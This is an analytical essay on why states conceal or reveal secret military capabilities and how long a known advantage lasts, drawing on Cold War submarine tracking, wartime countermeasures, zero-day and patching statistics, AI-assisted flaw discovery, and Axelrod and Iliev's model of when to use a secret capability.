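It is hard to say how much of this Walker caused. Long credits the spy ring with the radical change in the Soviet programme. But Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains the move to the bastions without mentioning a spy: longer-range missiles made it possible, improving Western methods made it attractive, and it suited a long-standing Soviet preference for defence. The Soviets had also probably started work on the new missiles before Walker told them anything, since the first submarines carrying them joined the fleet only about five years after he began spying, and such a missile usually takes longer than that to develop. His information may have mattered more for quietness, because a navy has more reason to spend money on silencing its engines once it knows it is being followed.

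The Soviet navy could not quickly escape the tracking after learning about it. In March 1978, more than ten years after Walker's first contact, the American submarine *Batfish* intercepted a Yankee in the Norwegian Sea and trailed it. The Yankees were still noisy and still had to cross the ocean to get within missile range. The Soviets needed new missiles and new submarines to solve these problems, whereas a U-boat captain could have escaped the Fido torpedo by following a radio message.

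The United States also needed years to recover. Long says the navy regained only some of its ability, in roughly the 1980s, more than a decade after the secret began to leak. American submarines now had to hunt in the bastions, waters that the Soviets were defending. U.S. Naval Institute (1985) called the bastions "a tribute to U. S. ASW" (anti-submarine warfare) and reported that Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, thought the Soviets would probably keep their missile submarines under the ice as a reserve. According to Stefanick (2025), Russian missile submarines probably still operate close to home, in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk.

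### Why anyone would announce a secret

While the tracking stayed secret, it gave the United States a military advantage but no political one, because Soviet leaders who thought their submarines were safe had no reason to be more careful. Mahnken quotes George Keyworth, President Reagan's science adviser, as saying, "There's no deterrence in a black program." Green and Long illustrate the problem with *Dr. Strangelove*, the 1964 film in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but hasn't yet told the Americans. Mahnken notes that the Soviet Union later fielded a real system along these lines, called Perimetr, and did not disclose it for some time.

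Secrecy can make war more likely. If each side has strong weapons that the other doesn't know about, both may expect to win, and a government that expects to win has less reason to compromise. A secret weapon also does nothing to reassure allies.

Showing a weapon can also help the opponent counter it, so Holmes suggests disclosing only what a force can do. For example, a navy could show that it can hit ships precisely at a certain distance without explaining how its sensors find them.

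Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth, adding deliberate lies. A French intelligence source had revealed what Western technology the KGB was trying to collect. A designer of the CIA's deception campaign, citing unclassified sources, said the Pentagon then fed the Soviets misleading information about stealth aircraft. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. That is consistent with a successful deception, but also with Soviet industry being too slow, as American intelligence had predicted in 1985.

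### Green and Long's two questions

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that a state in a long peacetime rivalry can benefit from revealing some of its secret military capabilities. Most earlier academic writing had assumed that states nearly always hide such capabilities. In Green and Long's theory, the choice depends on whether the state has another way to do the same job and how easily the opponent could fix the weakness that the capability exploits.

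Long explains the published summary's phrase "can potentially be duplicated" in terms of the holder's own stock of capabilities, although the phrase might suggest that rivals can build the capability too. A state with several ways to do something can still do it after losing one.

| | The opponent could fix the weakness easily | The opponent would struggle to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The holder has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on how long the fix would take |
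| The holder has substitutes | Depends on how much the holder would miss it | Reveal |

Green and Long cite CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s, as an obvious case for concealment. We know about it from East German intelligence sources. It was allegedly meant to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily, and may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

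The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet radio conversations as evidence that Moscow was lying about the incident. This showed the Soviets that the Americans could listen to those channels. But the Americans had other sources, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to welcome an expensive overhaul of their communications.

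The anti-submarine case matters more to the theory because American policy changed over time. In the 1960s the tracking was unique and seemed easy to counter, so the United States hid it. By the 1980s the navy was confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build truly quiet submarines, whatever they heard about American methods. Navy leaders began to discuss the subject openly, including in testimony to Congress. In 1985 Navy Secretary John Lehman said that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines "in the first five minutes of the war". According to Ford and Rosenberg's *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*, the navy's strategy explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain", meaning an American military industry too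 large for them to match.

The case fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. The navy was expanding in the 1980s and needed money from Congress, which gave its leaders a reason to advertise. Walker had also already told the Soviets much of what the navy had once tried to hide, although American officials did not know this until his arrest.

Long judges the disclosures "fairly effective". That is difficult to check, since the Soviets had begun to move to the bastions and build quieter submarines before the disclosures began. The announcements may have added to Soviet pessimism about the arms race, but they cannot have caused decisions taken in the 1970s. They also drew criticism at home. Brooks, a former submarine commander, recalls that critics, especially academics, called the prospect of such a campaign dangerously escalatory. A government that expects to lose its missile submarines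 early in a war has a reason to fire their missiles first.

Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, raise the risk that disclosure spreads technology. Green and Long ask how quickly the opponent can fix its weakness, but the opponent might also copy the capability, as the Royal Navy feared when it held back its almost unsweepable mine in 1938. An announcement aimed at Moscow also reaches every other government, and some may have better engineers or less to fear from a copy.

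The risk that an announcement will help imitators depends on what it reveals. American admirals said publicly that they could find Soviet submarines, but they did not publish the design of their sonar. Imitators still needed quiet submarines, trained crews and a network of seabed microphones, so knowing that detection was possible did not help them much. The risk is greater when the idea itself is the hard part, or when a demonstration gives someone else a working specimen.

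### Announcing a weapon to provoke a reaction

Green and Long treat the opponent's reaction mainly as a cost of disclosure. Mahnken adds that a state may disclose a capability because it wants a reaction. A rival that spends heavily on defence against a new bomber, for example, has less to spend on attack. He recommends planning at least three moves: what to reveal, how the rival will probably respond, and what to do next.

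His criteria for deciding include how easily the rival can counter the capability, how much the rival thinks it changes the military balance, how the rival's bureaucracy would respond, how much effort a countermeasure would take, and how soon the holder could take the next step. The last criterion helps explain why some exposures do little harm, because a holder with a successor almost ready can let the rival spend years on defences against the old model.

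Mahnken's example is the B-1 bomber, which the United States developed openly. It was designed to fly low, under Soviet radar, so the Soviets needed better radars, missiles and interceptors to stop it. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed that the ability of American aircraft to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced the Soviets to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. But the Soviet Union had already spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s, long before the B-1 existed, so much of the later spending might have happened anyway. Weinberger also had an interest in justifying American bombers.

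A state can also announce capabilities it doesn't have. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers past in a way that made them look like many more. Mahnken suggests that the United States might reveal abandoned projects to lure rivals into pursuing dead ends. Such a bluff can backfire if the rival builds weapons to counter the imaginary threat.

He acknowledges that competing interests are an obstacle. The officials who run a weapons programme want publicity because it brings in money, security officers want silence, and commanders want both secrecy and enough openness to train. The stealth announcement during the 1980 election campaign suggests that the decision to reveal a weapon may owe more to domestic politics than to any plan for influencing the enemy.

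### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Long doubts that a crisis is a good time to reveal a secret capability. The opponent may back down, spend two years fixing the weaknesses it has just learned about, and then resume the dispute. The revealing state would have given up its secret for a two-year delay, unless it could turn the opponent's retreat into a lasting settlement. Mahnken also thinks a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons that brought two states to the edge of war.

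Jensen (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, is more hopeful. He and his co-authors at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, built a formal model of a long rivalry between an aggressor state and a defender. Each believes that one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither knows exactly how strong the other is. War harms both sides, so a rational state fights only if it misjudges the balance of power, fears that its position will get worse, or cannot divide what is in dispute.

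A simple calculation shows how revealing a weapon could prevent a war. The numbers are invented and do not come from the CSIS model.

*expected gain from war = probability of winning × value of the prize − cost of war*

Suppose a government values an island at 100, expects to lose 40 by fighting for it and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Its expected gain is 60 − 40 = 20, more than the 0 it gets by doing nothing, so it attacks. If the defender reveals a weapon that cuts the chance of winning to 30 per cent, the expected gain falls to −10 and the government holds back. Long's objection is that if the government later finds a countermeasure that restores its chance to 60 per cent, it will again want to attack.

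Jensen finds three situations in which revealing a weapon makes sense. In one of these, "reveal to substitute", a state is much stronger than its rival realises and shows the weapon instead of making a riskier display of force, such as sending aircraft carriers. The rival's intelligence services have to notice the weapon and draw the right conclusion, so the state needs to know what they watch and how they report.

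"Reveal to reduce risk" applies when the two sides are about equally strong but one has become reckless. Jensen borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people take bigger gambles when they feel they are losing. In his hypothetical example, China blockades Taiwan because of economic decline and struggles among its leaders, and the United States reveals a new weapon to make those leaders reconsider.

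This is harder than it sounds. In the example, if the leader expects to lose office by backing down, and counts that as a loss of 20, he will prefer to attack, at −10. The defender would have to cut the leader's chance of winning below 20 per cent to make him prefer backing down. A leader who wants to gamble might need even worse odds. Better information about the military balance would not solve his political troubles at home.

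In "reveal to compensate", a state shows off new weapons because its forces have done badly in another war. Given Russia's performance in Ukraine, Jensen expects it to do this more than the United States. But Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in March 2018, four years before the full-scale invasion, so Russian displays since the invasion are not strong evidence for this explanation. Conversely, if American weapons appear to be failing in Ukraine or the Middle East, China has less reason to reveal anything and can keep its secrets while it modernises.

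The CSIS study illustrates these situations mostly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea, so it shows when revealing a weapon could work rather than how often it has. Its disagreement with Long is partly about what counts as success. Jensen values the time a reveal gives for negotiation, while Long asks what remains after the opponent has adapted. Two years might matter a great deal to a government that expects an imminent attack.

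### The weapon that nobody has practised with

Keeping a weapon too secret may harm even a holder who has no interest in deterrence. Holmes notes that a force that never practises with a weapon under realistic conditions will probably use it badly, and that the weapon may not work at all. He cites Rear Admiral Bradley Fiske, who wrote a century ago that only an expert user can get the most out of a fighting machine.

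Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in the utmost secrecy in the 1860s. The army had little opportunity to work out how best to use it, and the gun made hardly any difference in the Franco-Prussian War.

Modern secrecy rules create the same difficulty for planners. The United States restricts its most sensitive programmes to short lists of named people, and an official on the list for a bomber may not be on the list for a cyber weapon. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants cannot learn what such weapons do. One American wargamer called them "magic pixie dust", because the players had to trust that they existed and would work. Commanders who know only this much about a weapon are poorly prepared to decide when to use it.

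## How long an advantage lasts once it is known

A commander deciding when to use a secret weapon needs some idea of how long it will keep working afterwards. Before the weapon becomes less effective, the opponent has to notice that it faces something new, learn how the weapon works, and field a countermeasure widely enough to matter.

In the table below, the time to notice starts at first use, the time to diagnose starts when the victim suspects a new cause, and the time to field starts when the victim knows enough to design a countermeasure. The table leaves out imitation.

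| New weapon and first use | Time to notice | Time to diagnose | Time to field an answer widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine gas, April 1915 | Minutes | About a day | About a week for crude respirators, months for good ones |
| Magnetic mine, September 1939 | Two weeks at most | Ten weeks | Eleven weeks for a reliable sweep, longer to treat the ships |
| Metre-wave airborne radar, early 1941 | Unknown | Up to a year | About six months |
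| Type 93 torpedo, February 1942 | A year or more | Unknown | Unknown |
| H2S bombing radar, January 1943 | Days | Weeks | Seven months for the first receivers, over a year for a few dozen |
| Ten-centimetre radar against U-boats, early 1943 | Weeks | About six months | Five months |
| Acoustic torpedo, September 1943 | About a day | Done in outline five months before | Weeks to issue decoys; time to general use unknown |
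| Stuxnet, second version, June 2009 | Twelve months | Five months | First Windows repair 46 days after discovery; time to install it unknown |
| Excalibur shells in Ukraine, by December 2022 | Unknown | None needed | Six weeks to seven months |

The delays came at different stages of the response. For the Americans, most of the delay passed before they noticed the Type 93. The U-boat command spent months misdiagnosing centimetre radar, and shortages in German industry held up countermeasures to H2S. The table is also biased towards weapons that have become public knowledge, and it cannot include any that victims have yet to notice.

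Germany was able to field a countermeasure to metre-wave radar quickly because even a crude receiver on a submarine can detect the radar before the radar detects the submarine. A radar pulse weakens with the square of the distance on its way out, and the echo weakens again on the way back, so the submarine receives a much stronger signal than the radar does. Fisher, in *The Impact of German Technology on the Royal Canadian Navy*, puts the range of the Metox receiver against aircraft at up to 30 miles, when the radar reached 5 to 10. The U-boat command got its first prototypes in August 1942, and by October virtually the whole fleet sailed with the device.

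Canadian escorts sank five U-boats between 24 July and 1 September that year, then none until 27 December. Fisher attributes much of this to the Metox receiver, because most Canadian ships still had metre-wave radar when most British escorts had the newer type. Autumn gales also contributed. In one convoy battle, almost half the U-boats reported that their receivers had broken down at some point.

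### Chlorine at Ypres

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres, Belgium, opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. Soldiers choked or fled, and a gap several miles wide opened in the front. The Germans captured more than 1,800 men, 51 guns, and ground they held for two and a half years. But their commanders had treated the attack largely as a trial and had few reserves ready to push through the gap.

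According to the Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare*, German prisoners had told the Allies that their army was experimenting with gas, and the British knew that some German units had been given respirators, but British intelligence did not follow up these warnings.

Identifying the gas still took only about a day, because chlorine is a common industrial chemical with a greenish colour and a smell like bleach. On 23 April British headquarters told its troops that the gas was probably chlorine and that they could breathe through cotton field dressings dampened with bicarbonate of soda. Chlorine dissolves in water and an alkali neutralises it, so a wet cloth removes some of the gas before it reaches the lungs. On 24 April the Germans released gas against Canadian troops, who improvised similar protection and gave up little ground. Four more gas attacks in May failed to drive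 the Allies out of the Ypres salient.

The army could also borrow a design, because factories that handled such gases already had simple respirators, as did warships, whose batteries could give off chlorine if seawater leaked into them. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* reprints a contemporary account of a design supplied by the Admiralty, a mouth covering of knitted fabric lined with cotton wool. Volunteers made over a million of these coverings, and the army sent them out towards the end of April. They helped briefly against thin gas but not during prolonged exposure, and they left the eyes uncovered. In May the army issued a better pad, soaked in chemicals that react with chlorine, but it also gave only limited protection.

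Britain took five months to copy Germany's chlorine attack of April 1915. On 25 September, at Loos in northern France, it released chlorine by the German method, and the wind blew some of the gas back over the British trenches. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, which dates the attack a day earlier, describes the race that followed between new gases and new masks. When Germany first used phosgene, a deadlier gas, at Ypres in December, British soldiers already had a helmet that protected against it. By then both sides expected new gases and had laboratories working on masks, so a new gas no longer caused the surprise that chlorine had in April.

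### The acoustic torpedo

In September 1943 Germany sent its U-boats back to the North Atlantic with a torpedo the Allies called the Gnat, which, like Fido, homed on propeller noise. U-boat captains could use it against a convoy's fast escorts and then attack the merchant ships.

Fisher (1993), in *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*, describes the acoustic torpedo's first big battle. Twenty U-boats lay in wait for two westbound convoys, which the Allies merged into a single convoy of 65 merchant ships. On 20 September an acoustic torpedo wrecked the stern of the frigate *Lagan*. That night acoustic torpedoes sank the *St. Croix* and the *Polyanthus*, and the frigate *Itchen* picked up 82 survivors from the two ships. Two nights later a torpedo sank the *Itchen*, and only three people aboard survived. The Germans also sank six merchant ships and lost three U-boats.

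The British had been expecting such a weapon. They had been experimenting with their own acoustic torpedo since 1942, and American Fidos were already sinking U-boats. The Royal Australian Navy's *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (1944) records that scientists worked out in April 1943 what a German version might do. They did not know how it would detect sound or steer, so they designed a decoy to defeat most of the likely combinations. A ship would tow two noisemakers 200 yards behind it and 100 yards apart, with each system producing at least ten times the noise of the ship. The design, called Foxer, used adapted minesweeping gear and was ready three months before the September attacks. The British fitted it to a complete escort group 17 days after the first reported casualty.

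Canada started later but moved faster. According to Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs*, the first experiments with a noisemaker made of pipes took place on 21 September, during the convoy battle, and the first sea trials followed the next day. Days later the Canadian navy was distributing 400 sets. As a ship towed the device, water pushed its metal bars together, making a loud noise. By November the Royal Australian Navy (1943) was describing another towed noisemaker, FXR, to its crews.

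But many captains disliked Foxer. It made a ship harder to manoeuvre, broke in bad weather, and drowned out the sonar that the escort needed to find the U-boat. Some ships left it unused for a considerable time. In October the Admiralty also broadcast evasive tactics, which required no new equipment.

The Australian report lists 28 ships that acoustic torpedoes had probably hit by early May 1944, 24 of them after the September battle. That is about three a month for more than seven months after the decoys appeared. There were only two possible cases of a ship being hit while towing a working British Foxer or following the recommended tactics, and in both the U-boat fired at fairly short range as it surfaced at the end of a hunt. Most of the ships hit later therefore had a countermeasure available, at least in principle, but were not using it. The list is an estimate, and according to the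 report a few earlier hits may have gone unrecognised.

The Germans misjudged the weapon too. A captain who fired one had to dive deep so that it would not home on his own boat, so he judged the result by ear. After the September battle, captains claimed to have sunk twelve escorts, but they had sunk three and wrecked a fourth. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the head of the German navy, took the claims as proof that convoy attacks were practical again. By November his offensive had collapsed, though air cover, codebreaking and extra escort groups contributed at least as much as the decoys.

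### Excalibur shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself using GPS. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office had published the shell's guidance method, its accuracy of better than 10 metres, and its 97 per cent reliability in tests (DOT&E, 2014), so Russia did not need to capture a shell to know to attack its GPS guidance.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are very faint at the ground. A much closer transmitter can jam them by drowning them out. An Excalibur shell that loses GPS must rely on its inertial unit, which works out its position from its own movements and becomes less accurate as errors build up.

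Ukraine's heaviest use of the shell in the war began with good results. The hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent in August, according to a New York Times report, cited by Kyiv Post, on nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The data for the later months were incomplete. Confidential Ukrainian assessments described in the Sun Journal also show the rate falling below 10 per cent over several months, after which the Ukrainian army stopped using the shells.

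Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, described a much faster decline in a statement to Congress. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes him as saying that Excalibur fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks, and that a new weapon stays at its peak for only about two weeks. Both accounts end at 6 per cent, so they may share some data. The slower decline is better supported because it rests on dated firings across three fronts. Six weeks could still be right for one sector after the jammers arrived there, but the table shows that two weeks is a poor general rule for new weapons.

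Russia responded quickly mostly because its army had built jammers long before the invasion. It still had to move them, tune them and learn where they were needed. The same jammers threatened other weapons that relied on GPS. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes leaked American documents suggesting that Russian electronic warfare was causing problems for the guided bombs the United States had supplied. When several weapons share a weakness, a single countermeasure can make all of them much less useful.

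### Why some armies adapt faster

Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, examined recoveries like these in his book *On Flexibility* (2011). He argued that an army cannot rely on predicting the enemy's next weapon and should prepare to recover from surprise. In his account, the armies that recover quickly have a doctrine that allows for doubt and for more than one way of fighting. They keep a varied mix of units and equipment, train commanders to improvise, and collect and share lessons quickly.

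When the Germans met the Soviet T-34 tank in 1941, their standard anti-tank guns could barely hurt it. They could respond at once with heavy anti-aircraft guns and field artillery because these were already there. In October 1973 Egyptian infantry stopped Israeli tanks with the Sagger, a missile that its operator steered by wire. Israeli intelligence had known about the Sagger, but tank crews were not prepared for so many. Within days they learned to watch for the launch and fire towards the operator, who had to keep steering until the missile hit. Finkel also counts the German recovery from Window, the foil that blinded German radar, as a success. His slow cases include the British army's adaptation in North Africa to the way the Germans combined tanks with anti-tank guns.

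His argument explains the Allied response to the acoustic torpedo, which was to adapt minesweeping gear, try a crude Canadian device in a day, and broadcast new tactics to every ship. The argument also fits the Bureau of Ordnance's rejection of the correct warning about the Type 93.

Still, Finkel may undervalue prediction. The Admiralty had Foxer ready because its scientists had forecast the weapon five months earlier. Their forecast was loose, so they designed for many possible torpedoes. Perhaps the lesson is to predict the type of weapon and stay flexible about the details. Flexibility is also hard to separate from luck. The Germans of 1941 happened to have an anti-aircraft gun that could destroy a T-34, and historians who already know which army recovered can easily find flexibility in its habits.

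### How long a software flaw stays secret

Researchers have enough cases of attacks through software flaws to calculate averages. In 2017 the research organisation RAND published a study of zero-days held by a private group that develops exploits. The flaws survived for an average of 6.9 years before somebody fixed them or an upgrade made them useless, The Intercept (2017) reports. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted about ten years or more. The researchers found no pattern that would let a holder predict which flaws would last. Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

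Zero-days last because other people seldom find the same flaw. Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, gives RAND's estimate that outsiders independently discovered 5.7 per cent of the flaws each year. If that rate stayed constant, the share still undiscovered by anyone else after 6.9 years would be:

*(1 − 0.057)^6.9 ≈ 0.67*

So rediscovery would have exposed about a third. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a much lower rate for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, where 3 to 5 per cent of known flaws were found independently within three years. RAND's rate would give about 16 per cent over the same period. The two rates come from different groups of flaws, and either could be wrong for another program.

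These figures are for flaws that their holders may never have used. The classic estimate for flaws in use comes from Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, researchers at Symantec. In 2012 they searched old records from customers' computers for attacks that nobody had recognised at the time, and found that attackers had used zero-days for an average of 312 days before the flaws became public. In the table's terms, that is mostly time to notice, and it is close to the twelve months for Stuxnet's second version. The true average could be longer, because the study could count only attacks that somebody eventually discovered.

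### Publicly known and still usable

A software flaw can stay usable long after the software's maker releases a patch, because many owners are slow to install it, as they were before the WannaCry attack. Some don't know that the faulty program is on their network. Others want to test the patch before installing it on a machine that runs a hospital or a factory. Some own equipment so old that its maker no longer issues patches. A patch can even help attackers, who compare the program before and after the change to find the flaw.

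The telecommunications company Verizon measures this delay in its annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition includes data on flaws that attackers are known to have used, as listed by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. According to CyberScoop, the more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully repaired only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to complete a repair rose from 32 days to 43.

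CISO Platform reports that even among well-run organisations, 60 to 70 per cent of the affected installations were still vulnerable after a week. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, which probably explains part of the slowdown. Abbasi (2026), whose company supplied over a billion repair records for the study, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that defenders are working harder but still falling behind.

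An attacker can keep using an exposed method against targets that have been slow to patch. Axelrod and Iliev give Chinese military espionage as an example. Vigilant targets often discovered it, but it continued for years because many others had not installed patches for known flaws.

Attackers have become quicker, although how much quicker depends on what is measured. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's figures for the average time between a patch and the first attack through the flaw, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. The negative figures mean that attacks began, on average, before the patch existed. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, concludes that this now happens routinely.

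The average time between patch and attack does not show whether most attacks came before or after the patch. Suppose attackers use nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch. The mean is minus 7 days, or 7 days before the patch, although nine of the ten attacks came after it.

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) uses a wider collection of flaws from the security company VulnCheck. Of the 884 that attackers were first seen using in 2025, about 29 per cent had been attacked on or before the day they entered the public catalogue of flaws, compared with 23.6 per cent in 2024. The follow-up, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), reports that the share fell to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Most flaws in this collection were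 therefore public before anyone was seen exploiting them.

The median gap between a flaw's publication and its first attack is still longer than the 43 days a typical repair takes, but owners cannot count on having that long, because about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days. A recent CISA directive calls for patching especially dangerous flaws in as little as three days, which is far faster than most organisations manage.

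### What AI has changed so far

AI could shorten each interval. It can help defenders spot intrusions, read captured programs and write patches, and help attackers find flaws or turn somebody else's patch into an exploit. According to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), the Verizon study found that attackers could now do in hours what used to take months.

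But AI does not explain the slower patching in the same study. CPO Magazine (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before the most recent advances. Kutscher, whose company Mandiant investigates intrusions, does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and says most successful breaches still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, but much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

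The clearest effect by mid-2026 was on the number of flaws found. Garrity reports that new catalogue entries rose by 45 per cent in six months, while the number newly seen in attacks rose by only 10 per cent. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped relative to the evidence. His company sells warnings about exploited flaws, so it has no obvious interest in playing the danger down. However, attacks often come to light months or years after a flaw is published, and many of these flaws were only a few months old.

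Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for software flaws, shows how flaws can be found faster than they are repaired. The company claimed 23,019 findings in May 2026, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published catalogue entries, and attackers had used one of those. Many of the rest may be duplicates, trivial or wrong. Others may be real flaws that nobody has yet repaired, which another group with a similar AI system could also find. RAND's rediscovery rate dates from a time when people did most of the searching. If rivals now run similar systems over the same programs, a secret flaw may last much less than 6.9 years, even if its holder never uses it.

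## Choosing the moment: a model of first use and three wartime decisions

Someone who knows of a secret software flaw has little reason to save it if they expect a rival to find it next year, but they can wait for a war if it will probably stay secret for a decade. Axelrod described this choice in 1979, and in 2014 Axelrod and Iliev turned it into a short mathematical model of when to launch a cyber attack. The model applies equally well to older weapons.

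### Saving a surprise for later

A double agent, a spy whom the enemy wrongly trusts, can probably pass on only one important lie, so his controllers don't want to waste him on a minor battle. Axelrod illustrated the choice of when to use him with a die game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. The best policy is to act on a three or higher, which makes $8.25 on average. Acting on the first roll, whatever it is, makes an average of $7, while holding out for a six loses an average of $3 because the waiting costs more than the six pays.

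In the later model, the number on the die represents the stakes, or how much the holder would gain by using the capability now. The stakes depend on both the capability and the importance of the occasion. For example, a secret about tank operations would be of little use in a battle fought mainly in the air.

### The model

Time passes in equal periods, such as years. In each period the holder sees the current stakes, *s*, and decides whether to use the capability. The holder doesn't know what the stakes will be later, only how likely each level is. The model needs three other numbers:

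- *S*, survival if used, is the probability that the capability still works next period if the holder uses it now.
- *P*, survival if unused, is the probability that it still works next period if the holder keeps it back.
- *w*, the discount factor, is how much a gain next period is worth today. At 0.9, a gain of 100 next year counts as 90 now.

The holder picks a threshold, *T*, and uses the capability whenever the stakes are at least that high. *G(T)* is the average of the stakes when the holder acts. If the stakes are set by rolling an ordinary die and the threshold is 5, the holder acts only on a 5 or a 6, so *G(5)* is 5.5. With a lower threshold, the holder acts more often but gains less on average each time.

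Let *V* be the value of holding the capability. If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder gains *G(T)* on average and still has a working capability next period with probability *S*. That is worth *G(T) + wSV*. If the stakes fall short, the holder gains nothing now and keeps the capability with probability *P*, which is worth *wPV*. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

*V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV*

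*V* appears on both sides because a capability that survives is worth as much next period as it was in this one. Collecting those terms and dividing gives:

*V = Pr(s ≥ T) G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) w(P − S)]*

Axelrod and Iliev worked through an example in which each number on the die is equally likely, *w* is 0.9, *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4. With a threshold of 3, the holder acts on four rolls out of six and gains an average of 4.5 each time it acts, so the top of the fraction is 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and *V* is 3 ÷ 0.52, or 5.77.

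| Threshold | Chance of using it each period | Average stakes when used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3, but 2 is almost as good. Waiting for a 6 is much worse, because the capability will probably stop working before a 6 comes up.

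There is a simpler way to see why 3 is best. Using the capability now brings *s + wSV*, and keeping it brings *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when:

*s ≥ w(P − S)V*

The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the capability, which is the extra chance of losing it multiplied by what it would be worth next period. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08. Using the capability is therefore worthwhile on a roll of 3 but not on a roll of 2, which falls just short.

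### When it pays to wait

A high *P* favours waiting, because using a capability that would otherwise last puts more future value at risk. Axelrod and Iliev calculated the best threshold for different values of *P*, always setting *S* at half of *P*. When *P* is 0.1, the weapon will probably be useless next year, and the best threshold is 1, so it is worth using on any occasion. The threshold rises to 4 when *P* is 1.

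A high *S* has the opposite effect. With *P* fixed at 0.8, raising *S* from 0.1 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1. If *S* equals *P*, the holder loses nothing by using the capability and should take every opportunity. Raising either number makes a capability more valuable, but a higher *P* favors waiting and a higher *S* favors earlier use.

Rare, very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six faces of the die represent stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the other numbers are unchanged, the holder should wait for one of the top three faces instead of the top four.

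The stakes in international politics can be far more uneven than this. Suppose they are 1 in 99 years out of 100, and 100 in the remaining year, when there is a war. Using the capability every year would be worth 3.11, and saving it for war 3.53. So the holder should save it, even though the chance that it will last until a war is only about 5 per cent. Saving it is the right policy given what the holder knows, even if the capability spoils in storage, as it usually will, and people call the policy a waste.

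Stakes vary less for some attackers. A criminal who steals credit card numbers earns roughly the same from them every week, so he should attack at once and continue for as long as he can.

Under the model, years of quiet are weak evidence that a potential victim is safe, because an opponent with a good secret capability may be saving it for a crisis. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

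The model also predicts that a growing trade in software flaws will give holders less reason to wait before attacking. When more people search for flaws, somebody else is more likely to find any particular one, which lowers *P*.

### Fitting the model to real decisions

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four cases but never put numbers into the formula. They judged that Stuxnet had a low *P*, a fairly high *S* and high stakes, all of which favour early use. For Iran's destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco's computers in 2012, they inferred that Iran must have thought the stakes were high, partly because it attacked so hastily. That reasoning is close to circular, because the model will fit almost any decision if an observer can infer the stakes from the decision itself.

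Axelrod and Iliev did find fault with the holder in one case. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with a patrol ship. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products, and it abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. Importing countries then began investing in other sources, so the two concluded that China had used up a long-lasting means of pressure on a minor dispute.

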